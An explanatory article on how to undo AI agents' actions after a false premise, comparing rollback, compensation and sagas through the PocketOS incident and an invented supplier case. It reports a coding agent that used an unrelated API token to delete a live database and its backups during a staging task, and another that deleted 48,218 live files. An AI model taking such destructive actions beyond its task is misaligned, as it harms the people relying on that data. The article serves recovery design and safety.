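# Undoing an AI agent's actions when a premise turns out to be false

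## The problem and a worked case

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can place orders, make payments, write to databases, send messages and save notes that other agents read later. An agent often takes many steps based on one premise, meaning a statement it relies on in choosing what to do. If the premise turns out to be false, somebody has to find the steps that depended on it and reverse them or compensate for their effects, while leaving alone the steps that were justified for other reasons.

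### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

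By that account, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers can test changes safely. It hit a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. For this it needed an API token, a password that a program uses to send commands to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the production data (the live records that customers were using) and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging ..." and had not checked whether the two environments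 shared the volume.

On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

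Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from when the two men connected. By those figures, most of the two days was spent reaching someone who could order the recovery. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane's repair work on the Saturday was therefore also based on a false premise, that no recent data had survived.

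PocketOS had little reason to expect this rescue. When another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the same command performs "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, and it extended that delay to the command after the PocketOS incident.

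Some parts of the story are better supported than others. Railway's account confirms the command, the token, the immediate deletion and the recovery, but differs from Crane's on the offsite backups and the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. The details of the staging job, the credential mismatch and the harm to customers come from Crane. The claim that the agent guessed rests on its own words, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised skepticism about such self-reported details. That caution is fair, because a language model composes such an explanation when asked, and the explanation may not match what produced the action. So the false belief that makes the incident relevant here is also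 its least certain part. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic that might have settled the point when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Five months later, a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live project files in 103 seconds. The post has since been deleted, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relayed it. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mistook links to the live files for ordinary folders, and the project's stored version history was also deleted.

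### The supplier case

Both of those mistakes were noticed quickly because data was missing. A false belief can also go unnoticed for weeks while an agent bases a series of ordinary business steps on it, all of which look fine. An invented case illustrates this and is small enough to use as the same test for every repair method.

A company buys only from suppliers that hold a valid safety certificate. Its purchasing agent reads that supplier B holds one. The agent then takes six steps, some based on what it read and others unrelated, and a second agent takes a seventh. The certificate later proves invalid, but both orders can still be cancelled.

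| Step | Action | What it rests on | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves B as a supplier | The certificate | Undo |
| 2 | Orders 400 units from B for $20,000, cancellable for a 10% fee | The approval | Cancel, for $2,000 |
| 3 | Books a warehouse slot | The order; separately, an unrelated delivery that needs the same slot | Keep |
| 4 | Emails a customer a delivery date | The order | Correct with a new message |
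| 5 | Pays an unrelated invoice | The invoice | Keep |
| 6 | Saves the note "B is our cheapest certified supplier" | The certificate, together with a comparison of prices | Withdraw |
| 7 | A second agent reads the note and orders $5,000 of goods from B on the same terms | The note | Cancel, for $500 |

The right repair costs $2,500 in fees. Doing nothing leaves the company with $25,000 of goods on order that its own rule forbids it to buy. Undoing everything also costs $2,500, but the unrelated delivery loses its place in the warehouse and a creditor has to return money it was owed.

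If B could obtain a valid certificate within a week, a sensible manager might hold the order open and save the fee. The case assumes that no such option exists, so that there is one right answer to measure against.

### Why this is harder than recovering from a crash

Databases can routinely recover from crashes because they distinguish committed work from unfinished work. A *commit* is the moment an effect becomes permanent or visible to others. Suppose the power fails during a transfer of $100 between two accounts, after the debit and before the credit. The database's log then contains a transfer that started but never committed. When the database restarts, it reverses the debit and keeps every transfer that did commit. Nobody has to discover the failure, since the machine stopped, or decide what to undo, since only unfinished work is reversed.

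That line doesn't help in the supplier case, because all seven steps committed. B accepted both orders, the bank paid the invoice, and the mail server delivered the email. An engineer reading the logs would find seven successes, and the $20,000 order that was wrongly placed would have the same status as the invoice that was rightly paid. The PocketOS deletion was similar. Abdelwahab writes, "The request was authenticated, and our API honored it", just as it would have honoured a routine deployment script. The fault lay in the reason for the step, which an ordinary log of actions doesn't record.

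Delay makes the problem worse. A crash interrupts work at once, but a bad certificate may go unnoticed for a month, and during that time any agent looking for a cheap supplier can use the note in step 6. By the time the company finds out, effects have also spread beyond its control. A company can save a copy of a system's state, called a *checkpoint*, and restore it later, which is called a *rollback*, but this doesn't remove messages from a customer's inbox. PocketOS ran into this limit when it restored its three-month-old backup. Customers who had signed up after the backup was made were missing from the restored database, but they still existed at Stripe, the payment processor, which kept billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks.

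### Four separate tasks

Recovering from a false belief involves noticing that it is false, finding what depended on it, correcting the agents' beliefs, and repairing its effects on the world. A system can do one of these well and still fail at the others, so it is useful to consider them separately.

A *premise* is a belief that an agent relied on when it chose an action or formed another belief. The agent first has to notice that a premise is false. The purchasing agent read the certificate once, and no later step checks it again. A correction has to come from outside, perhaps from the certifying body or a suspicious buyer, and the agent has to connect it with a decision it made weeks before. An agent may carry on even when it can see contrary evidence. Abdelwahab's impression from watching agents use Railway is that an agent that makes a mistake "tends to keep going" and sometimes does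 more harm while trying to fix it.

Finding what depended on the premise requires a *dependency record*, a stored record of which beliefs and actions depend on which others, usually drawn as a graph. In the supplier case, one path runs from the certificate to the approval, then to the order, then to the customer's email. Another runs from the certificate to the note, then to the second agent's $5,000 order. The second path is easy to miss because the purchasing agent didn't place that order and may not know it exists.

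The entries in such a record are *justifications*. A justification is a recorded reason for a belief or decision, listing the premises that support it. It fails if any of its premises fails, but a step stands as long as at least one of its justifications holds. The note has a single justification with two premises, the certificate and the price comparison, so it no longer stands once the certificate fails, even though the prices were right. The warehouse slot has two justifications. The one based on B's order fails, but the one based on the unrelated delivery is *independent support*, a justification that still holds after the first has failed. A record that stored only one reason per step would give the wrong result for the slot.

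Repairing beliefs means *retraction*, which is withdrawing a belief without necessarily believing its opposite. The purchasing agent should stop treating B as an approved supplier and withdraw the note. It should not conclude that B's goods are dangerous, because an invalid certificate means only that nobody has vouched for them. It also should not put another name into the note until it has looked again at the remaining suppliers. The second agent needs the correction too. If it copied the claim into its own memory, deleting the original note will not remove the copy.

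Repairing the world is different because it deals with *effects*, the changes that an action makes outside the agent, such as a database row, a payment or a sent message. Some effects can be fully reversed. The approval is a row in the company's own supplier list, so an administrator can set it back. The orders need *compensation*, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Cancelling them stops the goods from arriving, but B keeps $2,500, and its sales records will show two orders placed and withdrawn. The email is an *irreversible effect*, one that no later action can remove. The customer has read the delivery date and may have made plans around it. A correction can limit the harm, but it helps less the longer the error goes unnoticed.

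The company still needs its 400 units. *Selective replay* means rerunning only the steps that a false premise influenced and keeping the rest. Here the agent would choose again from the suppliers with valid certificates, place a new order, and include the new delivery date in the message that corrects the old one. It would not pay the invoice a second time.

*Over-retraction* is undoing steps that were still justified, as when the agent gives up the warehouse slot. *Under-retraction* is leaving in place steps that were no longer justified, as when the second agent's order goes through. An agent can also undo its actions without correcting the belief behind them, or the reverse. If it cancels both orders but forgets the note, the next agent to read the note may well order from B again. If it only deletes the note, $25,000 of unwanted goods are still on the way.

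### Seven approaches

The available methods come from database recovery, two branches of logic-based AI, and current agent design. They differ in whether they assume that anyone can accurately record which steps depended on which beliefs, and in how much they undo when the record is in doubt.

1. A company can restore an earlier state, returning the whole system to a checkpoint from before the error and giving up whatever sound work came after it.
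2. It can compensate for each action, giving every step a counterpart in advance, such as a cancellation for an order.
3. Engineers can trace which actions used which data, then follow the trail from the bad item to everything that read it, directly or at one remove.
4. A system can record the reasons for beliefs and actions, as the programs known as truth maintenance systems do, and withdraw whatever has lost its last justification.
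5. The formal theory of belief revision works without recorded reasons, and sets out rules for giving up a belief while keeping as much as possible of the rest.
6. Designers can hold effects back until someone has checked the premises, so that less ever needs repair.
7. Or they can leave the repair to the model, handing it the history and the correction and relying on its judgement about what to fix.

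## Restoring an earlier state

Rollback needs less information than any other method of repair. It requires knowing roughly when the trouble started and having a saved state from before then, or a log good enough to rebuild one. Nobody has to work out why the agent acted or which step followed from which. If the purchasing agent read the certificate on 3 March, restoring the company's systems to their state on 2 March removes every effect of that reading from those systems. That includes effects nobody recorded, such as a copy of the note in a second agent's memory, which a method that follows recorded dependencies would miss. The restoration also removes everything else from the same period.

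### Write-ahead logging and ARIES

Databases can make this kind of repair to their own data very dependably. A database changes copies of its data in memory and writes them back to disk later, in blocks called pages. It groups operations that must take effect together or not at all, like the debit and credit of a transfer, into a transaction. After a power failure, the disk may lack changes from transactions that committed and contain changes from transactions that didn't. Under *write-ahead logging*, the database writes a description of each change to a log on disk before it overwrites the page. It also doesn't treat a transaction as committed until all its log records are on disk.

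*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) builds a complete recovery method on this rule, and IBM's Db2 and Microsoft's SQL Server still use the method. Each log record has a sequence number and identifies the transaction and the page. It also gives the number of the transaction's previous record and holds enough information to redo or undo the change. For a debit of $100, that information could be the balances before and after, or the instruction to subtract 100. Each page carries the number of the last record applied to it, so comparing that number with a log record's number shows whether the record's change has reached the page.

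After a crash, ARIES makes three passes over the log. The analysis pass reads forward from the last checkpoint, which lists only the transactions in progress and the unsaved pages at that moment, to find which transactions never committed and which pages may be out of date. The redo pass then reapplies every logged change that is missing from its page, including changes that ARIES will later reverse. This restores the database to its exact state at the time of the crash, so the undo pass has a known starting point. The undo pass works backwards from the newest record and reverses every change that an uncommitted transaction made.

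The machine may crash again during the undo pass, so ARIES logs the reversals as well. Suppose a transaction made changes 1, 2 and 3. When the database reverses change 3, it writes a *compensation log record*, which describes the reversal and points to change 2 as the next one to reverse. If the power fails after the database reverses change 2, the restart finds the latest pointer and continues with change 1. ARIES never reverses a compensation log record, so it makes only one reversal per change, however often the machine fails. Several earlier systems could reverse the same change more than once, or reverse a reversal, and Mohan and colleagues write that this caused "severe problems in real-life customer situations".

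In the supplier case, too, if the repair stops after the first cancellation, whoever resumes it needs a durable record that B has already cancelled the order and taken its fee.

### Why the guarantee ends at commit

Reversing a failed transaction is harder if another transaction has already read its data. In *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their textbook on database recovery, Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987) address this by restricting the *schedule*, the order in which the database carries out the steps of several transactions. A schedule is *recoverable* if no transaction commits before every transaction whose data it read has committed. It is *cascadeless* if transactions read only data from committed transactions. It is *strict* if, in addition, no transaction overwrites a value until the transaction that wrote it has committed or been aborted (cancelled).

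An example with three transactions, adapted from *Transactional Information Systems* (Weikum and Vossen, 2002), shows how these properties differ. T1 writes items x and y. T2 writes x and reads y. T3 writes only u, which the other two neither read nor write.

| Schedule | Order of steps | If T1 aborts where it would have committed |
|---|---|---|
| Not recoverable | T1 writes x and y; T2 writes x and reads y; T3 writes u; T3 commits, then T2, then T1 | T2 has already committed after reading T1's value of y |
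| Recoverable | The same reads and writes, but T1 commits before T2 | The database must abort T2 as well |
| Cascadeless | T1 writes x and y; T2 writes x; T1 commits; only then does T2 read y; T3 writes u; T3 commits, then T2 | T2 has read nothing from T1, but putting back the old x would erase T2's value |
| Strict | T1 writes x and y and commits; only then does T2 write x and read y; T3 writes u; T3 commits, then T2 | The database puts back the old x and y |

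The second row shows a *cascading abort*, in which one transaction's failure forces the database to abort every transaction that read from it. T3 survives in all four rows because it read nothing that T1 wrote, just as the unrelated invoice should survive in the supplier case. A database can therefore already do a form of selective repair before commit. In practice, designers avoid cascades because they require a lot of bookkeeping and one abort could force any number of others. Course notes from the University of Washington describe a common way to get all three properties, in which each transaction locks what it writes until it has committed. That works for transactions that last a fraction of a second, but no company could lock its supplier list for a month while it waits to find out whether a certificate is genuine.

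When a database commits a transaction, it guarantees not to abort that transaction later. Bernstein and colleagues write "Either way we are doomed" about the case in the first row of the table. If T2 stands, it depends on a value that should never have existed, but aborting it would break the guarantee.

If a premise turns out to be false after the transaction commits, the company is in a similar position but has no aborted transaction to start from. A database treats a value as bad only if the transaction that wrote it aborted, so ARIES would restore the false certificate after a crash.

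Bernstein and colleagues also describe a dependency that no database can trace. A person reads T1's output on a screen and types something into T2 because of it. If T1 then aborts, T2 should abort too, but the database has no record of the connection. An agent creates the same kind of dependency when it reads the certificate into its context, the text that the model works from, and later sends an order. The database records the read and the write, but not the link between them.

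### What agent tools save and restore

Some coding agents offer a way to restore earlier states, such as Claude Code's rewind feature. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the latest 100. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both to one of these points. The restore covers files that the agent changed with its own editing tools. It misses changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), most changes from other sessions, and files that are links to other files. Anthropic's guide for developers building their own agents on the same software lists the same limitation for shell commands.

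Claude Code also deletes a session's snapshots, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one, so there may be no snapshot left to restore if an error is discovered later. The documentation tells users to keep using ordinary version control for permanent history. Neither snapshots nor version control would have helped PocketOS, because the volume it lost was on Railway's machines.

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, save the agent's working state. *AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) extends one of them, LangGraph, with checkpoints that hold the conversation, tool call records, environment variables and intermediate reasoning. Restoring a checkpoint opens a new branch and keeps the old one, so an agent can try several continuations from the same point.

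If step *i* of an *n*-step job can be done in *x*ᵢ ways, running every combination from the start takes *n* × *x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ steps. Restoring checkpoints reduces this to *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + … + *x*₁*x*₂…*x*ₙ. For a four-step job with one way to do the first step and two ways to do each of the others, that is 32 steps without checkpoints and 15 with them. In a test that compared prompts for a report on paper abstracts, AgentGit finished faster than LangGraph alone and two other frameworks, with output of similar quality. The task only involved reading and writing text, so the test gives evidence about saving computation but not about undoing a payment.

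AgentGit depends on compensation, which means running reverse actions, to undo effects outside the agent. In an example from the project's README, MAS-Infra-Layer's *Agent Git*, an agent creates three orders in a simulated database and the developer then returns to a checkpoint from before the first. The conversation goes back, but all three orders remain. To remove them, the developer has to write a reverse function for the ordering tool in advance and run it as part of the rollback.

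Newer research systems save more of the agent's surroundings. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that supervise other agents. The system records every exchange between an agent and its environment as an event, and can copy the running agent together with its file system, so a supervisor can continue from any past state. Restoring a past state does not cancel an order placed with a supplier, however, because the supplier's order book is outside both the agent and its file system.

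*GitLake* (2026) describes commits, branches and merges for the large shared tables that companies use for analysis. Bauplan, the company behind it, has run millions of jobs on hundreds of thousands of branches. Going back to an earlier commit restores the tables, but it can't reverse decisions that people or agents have already made using the later versions.

*L3M* (2026), which presents another system for running agents, states that a rewind does not restore "what has already left the host", such as a web request. When L3M rewinds, it marks the point of return, restores the files, and keeps its log, including the record of what happened after that point.

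A complete restore removes the correction along with the error. The purchasing agent learned after the checkpoint that the certificate was invalid, so a restored agent trusts the certificate again and may approve B a second time unless someone corrects it. *Planarian* (2026) avoids this by restoring the environment but not the agent's context, so the agent remembers its failed attempts. Claude Code users get a similar result when they restore the files and keep the conversation. The agent then has the correction, but its context still contains everything it concluded from the certificate, and someone has to deal with those conclusions separately.

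Rollback is also a minor subject in research on agents with lasting memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works and finds more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from errors in it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability", but describes its corpus as a map of the field, not a complete count.

### Duplicate requests after a restore

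A restored agent can also repeat actions whose effects survived the restore. Services such as banks often recognise a repeated request by a unique reference that the sender attaches. When a conventional program crashes and retries a payment, it sends the same reference, and the bank returns the first result without paying twice. A restored agent has no memory of the payment, so it writes a new request. If it also generates a new reference, the bank treats the request as a new payment.

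Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank and Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B. They restored the agent to a point just before a payment that had already gone through. All ten restored runs produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. This is a small test with one model. A stronger model might check the bank's transaction list first, but it would also have no memory of the payment.

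Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found that users had reported problems with tool effects in every one, including duplicate emails in CrewAI and duplicate charges in n8n. None of the 12 ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once. They note that Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding cannot undo outside effects. They also cite a LangGraph maintainer who confirmed that tools can run again when an agent resumes and that this is hard to fix.

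One precaution is to store the reference where the restore can't reach it, so that the resumed agent finds and reuses it. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of records that agents share with businesses, requires this. Another precaution is to save the responses to completed calls and return them when the agent repeats a call. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a recovery system called Crab does this. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second language model compare each new request with the log. If the amount and recipient match, the agent gets the old response. If they differ, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They had not yet built this, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes.

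These safeguards suit an agent that should repeat its actions exactly, but an agent that acted on a false premise should change some of them. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) notes that "replay" can mean either serving the recorded result or making a new call. In the supplier case, the agent should reuse the recorded result for the invoice and make a new call to order the 400 units. A log of calls doesn't show which kind of replay each step needs.

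### Rollback in the supplier case

Suppose the saved state covers both agents' memories and the company's own database, including its ledger, its purchase records and its warehouse bookings. Restoring everything to the moment before step 1 has these results:

| Step | After the restore | Right outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval of B | Gone | Yes |
| 2. Order for $20,000 | In force at B, but the company's record is gone | No |
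| 3. Warehouse slot | Gone, so the unrelated delivery loses its place | No |
| 4. Email | The customer still expects the old delivery date | No |
| 5. Unrelated invoice | The creditor has the money, but the record of payment is gone | In part |
| 6. Note about B | Gone | Yes |
| 7. Order for $5,000 | In force at B, but the company's record is gone | No |

Rollback corrects the agent's beliefs but leaves most of the effects of its actions in place. Nobody has asked B to cancel either order, so the company pays no cancellation fees and B will deliver both. If the company had done nothing, it would have received the same goods and still had a record of ordering them.

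The problem gets worse when the agents resume work. Even if somebody tells the purchasing agent about the certificate, it will find no order for the 400 units it needs and will place one with another supplier, so 800 units will arrive. A duplicate check at B can't catch the new order because it goes to a different company. The purchasing agent will also find an unpaid invoice.

Keeping the log when restoring an earlier state, as L3M does, prevents the worst of this. Before the agents resume, someone can read the entries made since the checkpoint and list every effect that remains outside the company. PocketOS had to do this for the customers Stripe was still billing. In this example, the list would include both orders, the email and the payment, but nothing in it would show that the payment should stand.

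## Compensating for each action

In the supplier case, both orders were still in force after the restore, so the company has to send cancellations to B. Under this second approach, it prepares a compensation like this for every step in advance.

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace's survey of the theory, describes a bookshop processing an order. Until the shop contacts a courier, it can roll back its own records and leave no trace. Once it has booked the shipment, it has to ask whether the courier can still cancel. If so, the shop may charge the customer a fee, and if not, it can only apologise. Even a bank transfer that the recipient sends back without a fee leaves two entries on the statement. Compensation leaves that evidence in place, so it still works after other people have seen the effect.

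### Sagas

The standard form of compensation comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to stop long transactions from holding on to data that shorter ones were waiting for. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of ordinary ones, T1 to Tn, and called the sequence a *saga*. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, and the designer supplies a compensation, C1, C2 and so on, for each step that the saga may need to undo. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensations make up for the ones that did. If the saga fails after step k, the full run is:

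T1, T2, …, Tk, Ck, …, C2, C1

The compensations run in reverse because a later step may depend on an earlier one. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the shop lowers its stock count, then packs the books and charges the customer, then arranges a courier. If that fails, the shop refunds the customer and unpacks the books before it raises the stock count, since it can't sell books that are still in a parcel. Reverse order is safe even if nobody knows which steps depended on which, because no step can depend on a later one. A saga therefore only needs to record the order of its steps, but it also compensates steps unrelated to the failure.

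An interrupted saga can also go forward, by retrying the failed step or finding another way to do it. This forward recovery suits temporary failures, such as a courier's website being down for a minute. Backward recovery, which means running the compensations, is for jobs that can't be finished.

A false premise fits neither case well, because no step failed and the saga may have ended weeks ago. In *ACTA*, a formal treatment of sagas, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) note that committing a saga removes the information its compensations need. In the original design, the last step has no compensation because committing it completes the saga, but they show how to change the rules to give it one. Some of the formal models that Colombo and Pace survey also keep compensations after the job succeeds.

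The purchasing company would need both changes and a way to start the compensations when a premise fails. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a policy engine that could do this, since it can roll back a committed effect as well as allow or block an action.

### When other work stays sound

Each step of a saga commits separately, so other transactions can read its results before the saga ends. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) worked out when a later compensation leaves those transactions' work sound. The outcome is *sound* if the dependent transactions could have produced the same final state without the original transaction and its compensation.

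If C commutes with every transaction in D, meaning that running C before or after that transaction gives the same result, one can move C back to directly after T. C then cancels T, leaving only D.

Suppose a shop has 20 units in stock and T wrongly adds 100. If D adds 30 and C then subtracts 100, the count is 50, just as if D had run alone. But suppose D is instead a rule that reorders whenever the count is below 50. D reads 120 and doesn't reorder, though it would have done so without T. C then brings the count back to 20, but the order still hasn't been placed.

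The second agent's order in the supplier case has the same problem. Withdrawing the note doesn't cancel the order, which the agent wouldn't have placed without the note. B's fees also keep the company from returning to exactly the state it would have been in. Korth and colleagues allow for this with a looser definition that requires the two final states to be alike only in ways the designer specifies.

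### What a compensation needs

To cancel an order, the company needs the order number that B returned, so the log must hold each step's outputs as well as its inputs. In most of the models that Colombo and Pace survey, the system registers a compensation when the step finishes. If the agent crashes after B accepts the order but before recording it, the order has no registered compensation. It is safer to log the intended order under the company's own reference first, then add B's number when it arrives.

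*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message from a failed web request doesn't prove that nothing happened. For example, a request can time out after the supplier has accepted the order. A saga that compensates only the steps it knows to be complete will miss that order, so somebody has to ask the supplier whether it went through.

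Compensations must also be safe to repeat, because the machine may crash while running them. ARIES handles this within one database by logging each reversal, but a saga has to handle it across several companies. *Accompanist* (2026), a system for programming services that work together, does so by cancelling a repeated transaction and carrying on. In a 2026 paper on business workflows, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues write that many developers can write and test a saga but "few get it right when the server crashes". They recommend durable execution, in which the platform ensures that each step takes effect exactly once and that the compensations run.

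A compensation can itself fail, for example because the agent has permission to place an order but not to cancel one. Some formal models allow compensations to have their own compensations, though Colombo and Pace find that real cases rarely need this. The usual fallback is to notify a person.

### Separating beliefs from the world

A saga repairs the effects of an agent's actions but doesn't change what the agent believes. In *External Transaction Logic with Automatic Compensations*, Gomes and Alferes handle the two separately by dividing a state into an internal part, the agent's knowledge, and an external part, the world. When an action fails, their logic restores the knowledge to what it was before the transaction, compensates for the external actions in reverse order, and tries another way to reach the goal.

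In a medical example, an agent gives a patient a medicine, adds it to the history of successful treatments, and then checks the patient's reaction. If the reaction is bad, the logic deletes the new entry so that the agent won't choose the treatment again based on a false record. The agent then gives a second medicine to counteract the first, after which it can try a different treatment.

This avoids the main fault of a plain restore, which erases the agent's record of the orders without cancelling them. But its effect on the agent's beliefs still depends on when the transaction began. If the purchasing agent read the certificate before then, the rollback restores its belief in the certificate. If it read the certificate afterwards, the rollback removes that belief along with everything else the agent learned during the transaction, such as the price comparison.

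### SagaLLM

A traditional saga requires a programmer to know the steps in advance, but an agent decides on them as it goes. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga to groups of language-model agents. Ding and colleagues call its model "the most principled response" to effects outside an agent. Their survey found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

In Chang and Geng's main example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. The compensation for each booking is to cancel it. Their system, SagaLLM, stores the inputs, outputs and status of every operation, together with the model's reasoning and the alternatives it considered. It also keeps a graph of dependencies, where an entry (oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ) means that operation oⱼ depends on operation oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ. Conditions can be combined with "and", "or"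 and other logical operators. When something fails, the system uses the graph to determine what to compensate, then replans only the affected part of the trip.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four problems from REALM-Bench, a set of planning tasks, alongside four models working alone. In one problem, friends are driving from an airport to a wedding when an accident triples the travel times around the airport. Claude 3.7 detected the accident but didn't increase the driving time. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a log of past actions that can't be changed, and recalculates only the part of a journey that remains. If the accident happens 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive, the remaining 30 minutes triple, and the new total is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

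These examples show that an external log helps a model keep track of what has already happened, but not how reliably SagaLLM reverses actions. Chang and Geng give sample schedules without success rates, and "compensation" in these tests meant revising a timetable, which didn't require any supplier to agree to a cancellation.

### Robust Agent Compensation

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) minimizes the model's role in recovery. RAC is an add-on for existing agent frameworks that intercepts every tool call and logs it as pending before it runs. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC compensates every completed call, starting with the latest, and adds a report to the agent's context.

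RAC first checks the developer's settings for a call's compensation. It then checks the tool's description in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of presenting tools to agents, where the maker of a "book flight" tool can list "cancel flight" as its counterpart. If neither specifies a compensation, RAC queries a language model. If that also yields nothing, RAC treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a print command, which would otherwise cause an error every time because there is no "unprint".

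RAC builds a graph of the calls from its log, but uses it only to order the compensations. It always compensates for every action. Perera and colleagues reason that retries and alternatives have already failed by this stage, so a partial rollback is unlikely to rescue the job.

RAC was tested against SagaLLM and a LangGraph agent, which was run with and without recovery instructions in its prompt. Most tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, RAC and SagaLLM had similar success rates: 97% each for an airline, 100% and 98% for a shop, and 99% and 100% for a telephone company. But the benchmark counts handing the customer to a human as a success. RAC completed 99% of the telephone jobs, while SagaLLM completed only 2%. RAC used 176,000 tokens (units of text that a model processes) per telephone job, and SagaLLM used 100,000.

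RAC used far fewer tokens and much less time than SagaLLM on five REALM-Bench problems. In the wedding problem without the accident, RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds, while SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took almost 11 minutes. The plain agent also solved all five problems every time, so they are a poor test of the value of compensation.

Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the prompt didn't mention. The table gives the number of successes in three attempts, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4.

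| Task | Agent alone | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down for a while | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two must be cancelled | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

The flight task is the closest to a real saga, and with GPT-5.4 every system failed it every time. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucinations, but three attempts are too few to tell. Some of RAC's other figures are also doubtful. On one REALM-Bench problem, the paper gives RAC three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another, apparently for the same model.

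The comparison with SagaLLM also needs care because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code, which failed when they ran it. They did so themselves after getting no reply from its developers. When they ran the repaired version on the permanent breakdown without limits, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Tying compensation to replanning does carry this danger, but the repairs may account for some of the behavior.

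### Should a model choose the compensations?

Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM relies on a model to find each compensation, work out its inputs and write the code that runs the plan. A mistake in any of these steps can cause new harm while the system is trying to repair the old. But a developer can't foresee every path an agent might take, or write a compensating action for every tool it might discover.

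Gomes and Alferes distinguish two cases. A robot that stacks supermarket shelves knows exactly what its moves do, so it can work out how to reverse them. A medical agent can't work out from first principles how to counteract a drug, so a person has to specify the treatment. Buying is more like medicine, because an agent can't infer from the word "order" that B charges 10% to cancel, or that the right to cancel lapses after dispatch.

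The RAC experiments don't settle the dispute, because the model chose the compensations in the main runs. Perera and colleagues also ran a version with compensations specified by hand. On the seven problems they report for it, both it and the standard version succeeded every time. They give no result for it on the flight task, where a wrong or missing cancellation matters most.

For orders and payments, it is better to pair each tool with its compensating tool before the agent starts work. An order tool always needs the same cancellation tool, so its maker can specify the pair once, and a model can suggest pairs for a person to check. Designers should not assume that a tool without a known compensation is harmless. This is true of a print command but not of an email, which also can't be reversed but does have an effect.

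### Sagas in the supplier case

Suppose the company has kept all its compensations, and a manager starts them when the certificate proves invalid. The result depends on whether the company has put everything both agents do into one saga or given each job its own. If each job has its own, the purchase from B (steps 1 to 4 and 6), the invoice and the second agent's order are three separate sagas, and the manager reverses only the purchase.

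| Step | One saga for everything | One saga per job | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval of B | Removed | Removed | Undo |
| 2. Order for $20,000 | Cancelled for $2,000 | Cancelled for $2,000 | Cancel |
| 3. Warehouse slot | Released | Released | Keep |
| 4. Email | Correction sent | Correction sent | Correct |
| 5. Unrelated invoice | Refund requested | Untouched | Keep |
| 6. Note about B | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Withdraw |
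| 7. Order for $5,000 | Cancelled for $500 | Still in force | Cancel |
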